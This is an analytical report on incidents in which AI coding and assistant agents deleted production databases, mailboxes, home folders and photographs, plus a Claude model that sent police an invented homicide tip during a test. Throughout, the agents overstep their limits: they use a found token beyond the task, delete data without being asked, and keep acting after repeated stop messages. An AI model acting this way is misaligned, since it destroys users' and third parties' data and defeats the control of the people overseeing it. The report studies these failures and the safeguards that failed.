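The Stack was sceptical of the affair. Lemkin never published his full prompts or sequence of events, so nobody outside Replit can check whether his instructions contributed to the deletion. The word "production" also overstated the status of an app he had built in nine days to test a product. He had an audience to entertain, and he could have read the documentation. Runtime called the deletion an apparently isolated incident in which no actual user data was harmed.

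These are good reasons not to use this case to estimate how often agents delete databases. One user's experience can't provide a rate, and measuring how often agents ignore instructions requires larger collections of incidents. But the argument for an enforced limit doesn't depend on a rate. Even a very careless prompt should not have been enough to empty a production database during a freeze. Replit's agent had direct access to live data, and Masad confirmed that it had deleted some. Whatever was in Lemkin's missing prompts, that access came from Replit's design, and every app built the same way had the same weakness.

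Another user describes a similar deletion in a thread on Replit's forum, *Change Management on Deployed Apps*. The user was trying to set up separate test and production databases with an outside provider when the agent deleted their database, which they managed to recover.

DAPLab's *9 Critical Failure Patterns of Coding Agents* (2026) provides more systematic evidence about the smaller faults of Lemkin's first week. Researchers at Columbia University built more than 15 apps with five coding tools, including Replit, and recorded every failure. They found hundreds, from minor display bugs to crashes, and sorted the most frequent and serious into nine patterns. The study supports Lemkin's complaint that he kept having to find and fix the agent's mistakes, but it doesn't show that agents often delete live data.

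Lemkin kept using Replit. By 2026 SaaStr had released more than 12 production apps built on it and used Replit agents for marketing and customer service. Replit also taught classes at SaaStr's annual conference that year, so his later praise comes from a business partner. According to heise online, he warned in July 2025, before those classes, that users should be completely certain which data an agent can touch, because it will touch that data and nobody can predict what it will do with it.

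## PocketOS and Amazon: agents that used more access than their task needed

Lemkin's advice to be certain what an agent can access is hard to follow when the agent can find credentials its owner has forgotten about. In April 2026, an agent working for a small company, PocketOS, found an access token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete the company's live database. In December 2025, according to the Financial Times, an agent at Amazon took down a service using an engineer's permissions. Both cases started a public argument about who was to blame.

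### From a login error to a deleted database

PocketOS makes software for rental businesses, mostly car rental companies, to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The fullest account of the deletion is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X on April 25, 2026. Crane describes the following chain of events.

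1. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging copy. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that the login details in one place didn't match those that another part of the system expected.
2. The agent set out to clear the error by deleting a volume, a virtual disk that PocketOS rented from the cloud provider Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
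3. Deleting a volume requires a token. The agent looked for one and found it in a file that had nothing to do with the job. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which people reach its software.
4. The agent sent Railway a single request containing the token, the instruction "volumeDelete" and the volume's identification number.
5. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database. The backups disappeared from PocketOS's account with it. Crane put the time at nine seconds.

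Railway confirmed the last three steps in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a statement by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab. The company also agreed that nobody had told the agent to delete a database.

Deleting a disk can sometimes fix a login error. A database usually keeps its password alongside its data, so wiping a test copy and starting again can clear a password mismatch. Crane doesn't describe the error in enough detail to show whether this would have worked. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Futurism warned that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own diagnosis, which is no better as evidence than the Replit agent's confession.

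Crane had written safety rules into the project's configuration, and Cursor adds instructions of its own. Like Lemkin's freeze, these rules were only text. The rule that the agent quoted afterwards prohibited destructive "git" commands, which manage versions of a program's code, unless the user asked for them. It didn't cover deleting a disk at a cloud provider, which does far more harm. Whoever wrote the rule was probably thinking about lost code.

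Anthropic already knew the model had this tendency. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, a test report released with the model in February, described it as "at times overly agentic" and prone to taking risky actions without asking first. In a video about the card, *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, Papirus recounts one of the internal cases. Someone asked the model to open a pull request on the code-sharing site GitHub, but the model wasn't logged in. It searched the system, found another person's misplaced token, and used it without asking. Anthropic concluded that none of these problems was serious enough to affect the release. Two months later, the PocketOS agent did much the same thing with a token that could delete a company's records.

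### Why a token for web addresses could delete a disk

Crane wrote that PocketOS would never have kept the token in a file if it had known what the token could do. Railway gave no warning when PocketOS created it. According to Crane, Railway's tokens could not be restricted by task, environment (such as staging or production) or resource, so every token gave full control.

Abdelwahab says Railway offers tokens with different levels of access. An account token works everywhere in a customer's account, a workspace token covers one team's area, and a project token covers one project and can be narrowed to a single environment. Railway also has a separate login method for other companies' apps that lets the user grant specific permissions. PocketOS's token was an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab conceded that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious and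 that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

The two accounts conflict about whether customers could restrict a token to one environment, but Crane's complaint about tasks largely holds. The ordinary tokens that Abdelwahab lists are limited in where they work, but he mentions no way to limit what they can do there. A token restricted to staging would have prevented the deletion. But PocketOS needed this one to manage web addresses, presumably those of the live system, so the narrowest suitable token might have been restricted to production. As far as Abdelwahab's description goes, that token could still have deleted the production disk. To apply least privilege fully, PocketOS would have needed a token that could only change web addresses.

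The agent also used the one route that deleted data without a waiting period. When a customer deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems, Railway waited 48 hours before removing the data, and the customer could undo the deletion during that time. The agent sent its request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the service instructions, and an older part of that API deleted volumes immediately. Railway had designed the dashboard for people who click the wrong button, but assumed that any API request with a valid token was intentional. That assumption was reasonable when every program using the API followed a script that somebody had written and tested.

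An approval prompt might not have helped much, because the request identified the volume by an ID beginning "3d2c42fb" and didn't contain the word "production". A careful reader would have noticed "volumeDelete" and refused, but one who believed the agent was cleaning up staging would have found nothing in the request to contradict that.

### Where the backups went, and how much data came back

Railway kept a volume's backups attached to the volume. Railway's documentation page *Backups* warns that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", which Crane quoted in his post. In an earlier thread on Railway's forum, tlonny, a customer who often wiped test volumes, had asked how to protect the backups from an accidental wipe of production. Another customer replied that it didn't seem possible.

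Backups like these help if a programmer corrupts some records, but not if the whole volume is lost. The most recent copy PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old.

The harm reached people who had never used the agent. When customers arrived to collect their cars on Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The restored database was missing businesses that had signed up in the previous three months, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

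When Crane wrote the post, he believed three months of data might be gone for good. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything, but it kept a second set of "disaster backups" at another location, whether or not a customer had set up backups. Abdelwahab explained that the deletion had only made PocketOS's backups "look unavailable". On Sunday Crane announced that the data was back. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying the restoration took 30 minutes once the two had been in touch.

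Railway stated that PocketOS had recovered all its data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) has the slightly more careful wording "apparently in full". Other descriptions still contain Crane's early figures. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), from the OECD's incident monitor, which uses AI to write its summaries, lists a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". The 30 hours in Crane's post ran from the deletion to the time of writing, and by then his customers were working again from the old backup. The data loss was real on Saturday but temporary, since customers got the missing months back on Sunday.

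Accounts also differ on the date. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* puts the deletion on April 24, which fits Crane's mention of a Friday afternoon, while Leib treats Saturday, the day of the post, as the day of the incident. Leib also wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's product, which would make one company responsible for both the agent and the disk.

PocketOS depended on Railway to get its recent data back. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the systems of a $124 billion Australian fund, with no AI agent involved. The fund had copies in more than one Google region, but those didn't prevent the deletion. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) explains that the fund kept its data only because it also had a backup with another company.

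### Kiro and the thirteen-hour outage

The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had interrupted a customer-facing system at Amazon Web Services (AWS) for 13 hours in mid-December. AWS rents computers and software to other companies, and Amazon both sells Kiro and uses it itself. Engineers had let Kiro make some changes, so it didn't have to look for a token, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", the setup in which the system ran. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* gives a detailed summary of the report.

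Rebuilding an environment from scratch is a common way to fix an obscure fault. In a test copy, this causes little more than a wait, but on a live system, customers lose the service until the new environment works.

Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. An engineer may hold broad permissions because a few jobs each year require them, but an agent that inherits those permissions has them for every job, including ones that need almost none. Amazon normally required a second person to approve such changes, but the Financial Times reported that the engineers had not needed that approval. One engineer could therefore put a live service at risk by letting Kiro work.

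The newspaper described a second incident, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the agent resolve a problem on its own.

Amazon published an unusually sharp reply, calling the December outage "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The outage had affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. An AWS spokesperson specified that the region was one of two in mainland China. No customer had contacted Amazon about the outage. The cause was a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), which Amazon argued could have led to the same problem with any tool or none. Its spokespeople added that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and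 that AI's involvement was "a coincidence".

Amazon's reply is convincing that the outage was small, since it only kept a billing chart from loading in part of China. The reply is less convincing about the cause. A misconfigured role explains why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did, and Amazon's post doesn't dispute that Kiro chose to delete and recreate it. Kiro asks first by default, but that doesn't resolve the question either, because users can change the setting and the engineers had reportedly let the agent work alone.

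Amazon called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". Its spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. By this account, the newspaper's mistake was to place the event in AWS.

A similar dispute followed in March. Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that somebody removed the reference before staff were due to meet to discuss it. Amazon responded that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its systems had allowed a user's mistake to spread too far. On March 11 it published another post correcting the Financial Times. The AWS commentator Corey Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, joked about how quickly Amazon published such posts.

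The Financial Times relied on anonymous employees, and Amazon has not released its internal review of the December outage. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the settings. After the outage, it made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. That change is consistent with both Amazon's account, in which access was the problem, and the newspaper's, in which nobody was checking what the agent did.

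### Could a person have done the same?

Amazon's main defence is that a person with the same access could have caused the same outage. This defence also applies to PocketOS, because Railway's API would have carried out the same request from anyone with the token. On May 7, 2026, less than two weeks after the PocketOS deletion, the hobby user muckenhammer-create (2026) posted *Production Data Loss* on Railway's forum. The user reported accidentally replacing a database volume and losing all production data. The post describes the user's own mistake and doesn't mention an agent. The reply pointed to the 48-hour grace period for deleted volumes, but warned that wiping a volume was different from deleting one.

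Narrower tokens, delayed deletion, backups kept elsewhere and a second approver would also protect a company from tired engineers and thieves with stolen tokens, as well as from agents. If PocketOS had only switched to a more cautious agent, a person who mistyped a volume's number could still have emptied the database.

So the argument is right about what made the damage possible, but it excuses the agent only if a person would have been about as likely to send the command.

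The nine seconds overstate how much the agent's speed mattered, because a deletion request runs just as fast when a person sends it. Agents are faster in the steps before the request. A person would have had to find the token, realise that it gave access to Railway's API, look up the command and find the volume's number. That might take half an hour, with several chances to wonder why a token for web addresses was involved or to mention the plan to a colleague. An agent can go through the same steps in a few rounds of its loop while the user reads email. Agents also do more work, and an agent that does ten times as many jobs as a person, with the same rate of serious mistakes, causes ten times as many accidents.

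Railway's 48-hour delay deals with this problem well because it gives people time to notice a mistake after the command is given. Amazon's second approver reviews the command before it runs, and a few minutes of review is a small delay compared with 13 hours of downtime.

The agent's willingness to guess is a bigger difference. Abdelwahab argues that a person who types a command knows why, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of the task, which can drift. He adds that people who notice a mistake tend to stop and get help, while agents often carry on. This contrast benefits Railway because it draws attention away from an API that deleted a company's data immediately. It also makes people look more careful than they are, since they carry on after mistakes too.

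Still, the human accidents that worry Railway's customers are mostly slips, such as when someone who wipes test volumes every week selects the wrong one. The PocketOS agent instead met an obstacle, searched for access that nobody had given it for the job, and used that access for an action nobody had requested. An employee would have had to take each of those steps deliberately, and most would probably have messaged a colleague first, if only because they would have to explain their actions later. The GitHub case in Anthropic's testing followed the same pattern with the same model, which makes it harder to treat PocketOS as a freak event.

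Nobody has published a good comparison of how often people and agents with equal access make such mistakes. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that errors were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures. The comparison with a person shows that companies need better limits on access, but without figures it is unclear whether agents make accidents more frequent.

### What the terms of service settle

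Contracts for AI coding tools already place the blame on users rather than the companies. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) studied 14 policy documents covering nine such tools, including those of Anthropic, Cursor and Replit. The documents generally give users the rights to whatever the tool produces and make them responsible for whether it is correct and lawful. Treude found that they treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of what the user intended, so a command the agent chose in effect counts as one the user typed.

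Under Cursor's *Terms of Service*, users who switch on automatic execution, which lets agents run code without asking, accept "all risks", including outages and data loss. They are also "solely responsible" for suitable safeguards, tests and monitoring. Crane doesn't mention whether PocketOS had switched the feature on, but either way, a broader clause makes users bear the risks of anything Cursor suggests. If Cursor is liable, it owes at most what the customer paid in the previous six months, or $100 if that is more. A company paying $200 a month could recover up to $1,200, which would pay for only a few days of rebuilding bookings by hand.

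Anthropic's consumer terms, which Treude quotes, make users bear the risk of "Actions" such as operating software, and cap what Anthropic owes. Those terms probably didn't apply to PocketOS, which used Claude through Cursor. Railway also limits its warranties and caps damages. Because each company in the chain limits what it would owe, the customer bears the remaining loss.

These clauses don't always apply. Large customers can negotiate separate contracts, and Cursor's terms acknowledge that some jurisdictions don't allow such disclaimers. Crane wrote on Saturday that PocketOS had contacted lawyers, but that was before the data came back.

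Treude thinks the arrangement is coherent when a person supervises the tool closely, but doubts that it is when an agent carries out many steps alone. The PocketOS case supports that doubt. A programmer can evaluate a suggested line of code before using it, and so can fairly take responsibility for it. Crane had no chance to evaluate the deletion because he learned of it only after it was over. The companies set out in their terms who pays, but those terms are poor evidence of who was at fault.

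They may also weaken the incentive to prevent accidents, since a company that owes a customer only $100 for a large loss saves little by preventing it. Publicity seems to have worked better. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, and by then Railway had changed its API.

### Dividing the blame

A fairer way to assign responsibility is to look at who could have prevented the damage, how easily, and whether they had reason to expect it.

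Railway was the most at fault. Its dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but part of its API could destroy the same data without that delay. Customers had asked about the vulnerable backups. Railway was also inviting agents onto its platform and, according to Crane, had promoted a new connection for AI tools the day before the deletion. It could fix the deletion problem for every customer at once and did so within days, which suggests that the fix wasn't difficult. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to review how customers create tokens.

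Railway's other response is to steer agents towards that new connection, which offers a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens for projects the user selects. Abdelwahab wrote that an agent using it can't "go rogue", but the PocketOS agent sent its request straight to the API with a token it found in a file. An agent that finds another such token can still do the same. The 48-hour delay is the better protection because it also covers requests sent straight to the API.

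PocketOS shares the blame. It left a powerful token where an agent could read it, and it had no recent backup that it controlled. In sungkhum's forum thread about the case, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one Railway customer remarked that anybody who doesn't keep a production key in a random file should be fine. One reader commenting on the site The Daily WTF went further and argued that PocketOS was entirely at fault. That seems too harsh. Leaving tokens in files is careless but very common, and Railway had not told Crane that a token for web addresses could delete his database. The documentation did at least include the warning about backups. Crane told ABC News that he thought PocketOS was protected, and that he would go on using AI every day.

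Cursor made the harness, so it could have stopped the command before it left PocketOS's computer. According to Crane, Cursor's documentation advertised guardrails that can block actions affecting production. This command was not easy to detect, because it was an ordinary web request and every cloud provider has its own name for deletion. Still, a second model checking the request, as in Claude Code's auto mode, would have had a fair chance of noticing the word "volumeDelete" in it. Crane also cites a Cursor employee's admission in December 2025 that a serious bug had let an agent run commands after the user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". Cursor therefore had reason to know that its limits could fail. Tom's Hardware had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

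Anthropic bears some responsibility, but how much is harder to judge. It had found the tendency in testing and released the model anyway, and a change to the model would have reduced the risk in every product that used it. But it disclosed the problem two months before the deletion. The warning was more useful to Cursor, which builds software around the model, than to a car rental software company that was unlikely to read a report of more than 200 pages. No model developer can promise that a model will never produce a bad command, so the companies that build products with the model, and those that use these products, have to plan for one.

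Companies other than PocketOS and Amazon have also given agents this kind of access. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season.

Responsibility is easier to assign at Amazon, which employed the engineers, built the agent and ran the service that failed. Calling the outage user error moves the blame from a product that Amazon sells to a person on its staff. But even if Amazon's account is entirely correct, the company was responsible for the role's excessive permissions, for letting Kiro inherit them, and for not requiring anyone else to approve the change.

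## Deleted mail, photographs and lecture notes

PocketOS got its records back because its cloud provider had kept a second set of backups. People who run an agent on their own computer often have no such provider, even though the agent may have access to all their mail or files.

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, on a Mac mini and had connected it to her email. She asked the agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about the incident and describes her screenshot of the chat.

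At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop and not do anything, and at 6:03 she typed "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands. It labelled one the "nuclear option", which was to trash everything from before February 15 that wasn't on a list of mail to keep, and another "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut down everything running on it. By then the agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

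The emails were probably recoverable, because the commands moved them to Gmail's trash, which normally keeps messages for 30 days. The press was more interested in Yue's job, and 404 Media's headline was *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her*. Yue called it a "rookie mistake". She had become overconfident after the same routine worked for weeks on a small "toy" inbox.

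### How an instruction to wait can disappear

Yue blamed compaction, the condensing of a long history to fit the context window. OpenClaw's *Compaction* explains that a model summarises the older messages, while the most recent ones stay as they were. The full history remains on disk, but the model no longer receives it. In a large inbox, an instruction could get lost like this:

1. The user writes the instruction at the start, so it is among the oldest messages.
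2. The agent searches the mail. Each search adds a list of senders and subjects to the history, which eventually nears the limit.
3. The harness has the older part summarised. The summary might record that the user wants the inbox cleaned up, which senders to keep and how far the work has got, but leave out the words about waiting.
4. The model now receives a description of a half-finished clean-up and nothing that forbids deleting. It requests the next deletion.

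The instruction to wait is easy to lose during compaction because it appears only once, in a history made up almost entirely of other people's emails. The toy inbox did not reveal this problem. If it was too small to trigger compaction, as Yue believed, the instruction was always in the agent's context.

Her diagnosis is plausible but unconfirmed, since the screenshot doesn't show the summary. Yue also mentioned a possible cause in the files of standing instructions that OpenClaw reads, some of which had told the agent to be proactive. She had deleted all such lines she could find, but wrote that she might have missed some. The agent later admitted breaking her instruction, but her complaint could have supplied the instruction again, so the admission doesn't show that the agent still had it while deleting. Compaction better explains why the routine failed only on the large inbox. Zhong and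 colleagues' 28 reports of dropped instructions also show that her case would not be unusual.

OpenClaw now does more to preserve what the user wrote. If the history is too long to summarise in full, it reserves a quarter of the summariser's input for the user's older messages. It also carries a copy of the current request through repeated compactions, and by default it checks whether the summary includes requests that are still open. If the summary keeps failing this check, OpenClaw uses the best one available and shows a warning. The documentation calls this fallback "deliberately lossy" and says that pending requests may be dropped. If the summary takes too long, OpenClaw can continue without a new one. The model can then still see the current request but not older facts that no summary had covered, and the chat shows no notice of the loss.

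After the deletions, Yue's agent told her it wouldn't happen again and saved a rule to its memory that it must show a plan and get approval before acting. A rule in a saved file is less likely to get lost than one in the chat, but only if the harness keeps supplying it to the model. Even then, it is only an instruction, like Lemkin's code freeze. Yue had asked only for suggestions, and an agent with permission to read mail but not delete it could have given her those.

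### Why the stop messages did not work

OpenClaw has an emergency stop that doesn't depend on the model. The harness compares each incoming message with a list and ends the run itself if the message matches an entry. The code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the list previously contained "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". The command "/stop" also worked. The message had to contain one of these and nothing else, so "STOP OPENCLAW" did not end the run, though "STOP" would have. None of the messages in Yue's screenshot matched.

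The harness treats any other message as ordinary conversation. OpenClaw's old default setting held these messages until the run ended, then gave them to the model together. If Yue's copy used that setting, the model could not have received her messages until it had finished deleting. The current default passes a new message to the agent during the run if the agent can accept it.

A message telling the agent to stop may still not stop it quickly. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, a new message doesn't interrupt a tool call that is already running. The harness carries out all the tool calls the model has requested before it passes the message on, and a single call can run a loop that deletes a thousand emails. Once the model receives the message, it may also misread it or carry on regardless.

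OpenClaw expanded the list almost at once. The release notes for version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Yue's posts, include "do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as messages that now end a run (OpenClaw, 2026). The code change also added "stop don't do anything". These phrases match Yue's last three messages almost word for word, although neither the release notes nor the code change mentions her. The new version also recognises stop words in other languages.

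A stop phrase still works only if it is the whole message. Otherwise, a request to change a task, such as "stop sending me the weather at seven", could abort whatever the agent is doing. But a frightened user is unlikely to remember which phrases count. OpenClaw's web page has a Stop button, which avoids the problem, but Yue was using a chat app on her phone. Anyone who plans to supervise an agent from a phone should try the emergency stop on a harmless task first.

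### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

Wang and colleagues distinguish users who tried to intervene and failed from those who had no chance to intervene in time. Yue belongs to the first group, and a developer who lost most of a project to Claude Code in September 2026 belongs to the second.

The agent was repairing software that analyses historical prices of stock options, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. Most of the work went well. One task was to rebuild a test environment, for which the developer kept a second copy of the project, called a mirror. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. The agent found that the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy first.

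The mirror contained 614 junctions. A junction is an entry on a Windows disk that looks like an ordinary folder but leads to a folder somewhere else. For example, the mirror can hold a junction called "prices" that leads to the live project's "prices" folder, so it doesn't need its own copy of those files. Anyone who opens the junction sees the live files as though they were inside the mirror.

A clean-up script usually deletes the files in a folder, then does the same in each folder inside it. When it reaches a junction, it should remove the pointer without going through it. The agent's script left the junctions in place, went through them and deleted what it found on the other side. A file it reached this way would have had an address such as "mirror\prices\2019.csv", which looks like part of the old copy, although the file existed only in the live project.

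The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files. By the developer's count, 7,332 were files in the old mirror that the script was meant to remove, and the other 48,218 were from the live project. The script finished in 103 seconds. The agent then wrote to the developer that he should stop and read because it had broken something.

The deletion also damaged the project's history. Git keeps earlier versions of a program's code so that a programmer can undo a bad edit, but it stores them in a folder named ".git" inside the project, and the script reached that folder too. It could not have reached a copy on a site such as GitHub, but the developer admitted that he had no up-to-date one. Other programmers on Reddit criticised him for this, with some justification.

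An approval prompt would have shown the developer a script for deleting the old mirror, which was a sensible step in the job he had assigned. He would have spotted the danger only if he had remembered the junctions and noticed that the script went through them. A trial run that only counted the files would have been easier to judge, because the count would have been 55,550 for a mirror that holds about 7,300.

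Antipov points out that Claude Code has a sandbox, which limits the files a command can reach. On Windows, it works only with WSL2, a way of running Linux inside Windows. The sandbox might not have saved this project, because it normally lets an agent change files in the folder where the agent is working. If Craig had started the agent in the live project's folder, the sandbox would have allowed the deletions there.

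Craig is the only source for this account. He posted it on Reddit, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the post is no longer there. Antipov adds that nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss. The description is technically plausible, since careless scripts do follow junctions, and the figures are consistent. But users sometimes blame the wrong program. One person reported that Claude Code kept destroying unsaved changes to a project, then found that a tool they had built themselves was resetting the folder every time it checked for updates.

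### Deletions that skip the recycle bin

Agents mostly delete from the command line, so files they delete by mistake rarely end up in the recycle bin. The usual command on a Mac or Linux computer is "rm -rf". The "r" deletes folders and their contents, and the "f" skips confirmation. The Windows equivalent is "rd /s /q". Programmers like these commands because they can delete thousands of temporary files without confirming each one.

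In December 2025, Claude Code was doing routine maintenance on a developer's Mac and ran "rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/". The first three items were project folders, but the last was the developer's home folder. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* lists the losses, which included the desktop, documents, years of projects and family photographs. The command also deleted the Mac's store of passwords, so Claude Code could no longer log in to Anthropic's servers. Docker sells software for isolating programs from the rest of a computer, so it benefits from such stories. Willison (2025) records that Claude diagnosed the command from the user's log. This diagnosis is better evidence than most agents' confessions, because anyone who knows the command line can check what the command would do.

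Recovery software can sometimes restore deleted files, because the data stays on the disk until new data overwrites it. But on modern solid-state drives, the computer uses a command called TRIM to mark the areas it no longer needs. The drive can then clear them, often within minutes, after which the files usually can't be recovered.

Google's Antigravity, a coding tool that lets users choose between several companies' models, wiped one user's drive partition (a section of a disk that works like a separate drive) while clearing a cache. Another user, Saw_Moe, reported in a post on Google's forum, *Claude deleted my one week work!*, that the agent had deleted a whole web app, a week's work, while trying to remove one conflicting folder. According to the agent's own explanation, which Saw_Moe posted, the cause was an "rd /s /q" command that had been running for more than 16 minutes. A Google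 representative apologised and passed the case on for investigation, but did not confirm the cause.

An accidental deletion can be hard to stop even when it is slow. Craig would have needed to react within 103 seconds to save even part of his project, and Yue had a few minutes but no stop message that worked. Saw_Moe had 16 minutes, but an agent that is deleting the wrong folder looks much like one that is busy with a long task, and the "q" ("quiet") in the command meant that it didn't ask for confirmation.

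In August 2026 a developer lost a home folder while Claude was building a sandbox. According to the developer's post, which Campbell (2026) shared, Claude tested the sandbox by running "rm -rf" on the real home folder, and the sandbox failed to block the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* appears to describe the same case. The developer blamed Claude Fable, but Tom's Hardware reports that one of Anthropic's safety systems had switched to an older model, Opus 4.8, before the deletion, which may have contributed. Any model should have run this test on a folder of worthless files, since nobody knew whether the sandbox worked.

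The same month, Claude Opus 5 was making a routine backup when it mistook the user's home folder for a temporary copy and wiped it. It responded with "Sorry, typo", according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. In this case and in Craig's, the agent was trying to delete a copy and deleted the original. It would be safer for the agent to rename the old copy and delete it a week later. This uses some disk space, but it gives the user a week to notice that something is missing if the agent has picked the wrong folder.

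### Who got their files back

In February 2026, the investor Nick Davidov posted that he had asked Claude Cowork to organise the desktop of his wife's computer. The agent asked for permission to delete some temporary Office files, and Davidov agreed. While trying to rename folders, it then deleted one that held about 15 years of family photographs. The files weren't in the trash, because the agent had deleted them from the command line, and iCloud, Apple's online storage service, had already copied the deletion. Apple's support staff pointed Davidov to an iCloud function that restores files deleted in the past 30 days, and he recovered the photographs. This account also comes from one person. If it is accurate, the approval prompt worked as designed but didn't protect the photographs, because the agent deleted their folder without Davidov's approval.

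William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted a year of lecture notes on constitutional law and the entire current syllabus. Baude recovered the files through Dropbox and told the story publicly as a warning, as Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire* reported in November 2026. The evidence is again the user's own account, though Baude gave it under his own name and had little to gain from it. Renumbering shouldn't require deleting anything, so a tool that could edit files but not remove them might have prevented the loss.

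Both sets of files survived because Dropbox and iCloud keep deleted files for a limited time, often 30 days. These services are mainly for keeping folders identical on several devices, so a file deleted on one device is deleted on the others too. A person who lets an agent tidy an archive in June and first looks for a wedding album in August could find that it can no longer be recovered.

Professionals can be just as vulnerable to these losses. Tom's Hardware reported in October 2026 that an agent had wiped a television season only weeks before its release. Even when the original footage survives such an accident, the editors have to make thousands of decisions again.

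A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't delete it. An agent with full access to the computer may also be able to erase an external drive that stays plugged in. The owner has to disconnect the drive while the agent works, or keep the backup with a service that stores old versions and doesn't let the agent's login erase them.

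## A false police tip and an attack on a volunteer: harm to people who never used the agent

Yue, Craig and Baude chose to give an agent access to their own mail or files, and each could have made a backup first. Agents also affect people who never chose to use one. In July 2026, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a murder. Five months earlier, an agent had published an attack on a volunteer programmer who rejected its code. Other people were running these agents, so the police and the programmer had no say in what the agents were allowed to do.

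### The invented witness

The Philadelphia police set up PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com to gather tips about open homicide cases, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that a tip about one of the cases arrived at 11:27 p.m. on July 18. The writer recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page and asked the police to get in touch.

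Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, wrote and submitted the tip during an automated test, and there was no witness. Anthropic disclosed this on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The page contained no description of a perpetrator, as Bot Mutiny points out in *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), so nobody could have matched one. The model also left out a name and contact details, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, so the police could not have contacted the sender.

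Anthropic had instructed the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a page with a police tip form, sending a tip is an obvious example task. An agent that books a table for somebody starts with a real name, date and number of guests, but nobody in this test had anything to tell the police, so the model needed to make up the tip as well as the task.

### What the list of forbidden actions left out

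Anthropic had given the model a list of things never to do. The tip broke none of the specific rules.

| Anthropic's instruction | What happened with the tip |
|---|---|
| Never log in or create accounts | The site takes tips from the public |
| Never enter personal data | The model gave no name or contact details |
| Never make purchases | Sending a tip costs nothing |
| Never submit anything destructive | The tip deleted nothing, though it could have misled detectives |
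| No rule about submitting forms | The model submitted a form |

If the model left the name blank because of the rule about personal data, the rule may even have made the tip harder to check.

Adding the rule "never submit a form" would also prevent an agent from looking up a book in a library catalogue, because a search box is a form. The agent could still press a button that reports a stranger's comment to moderators, or open a chat with a nurse on a clinic's website. Anthropic could forbid those actions too, but only after somebody had thought of them, and the test took the model to random pages that nobody had checked for such risks.

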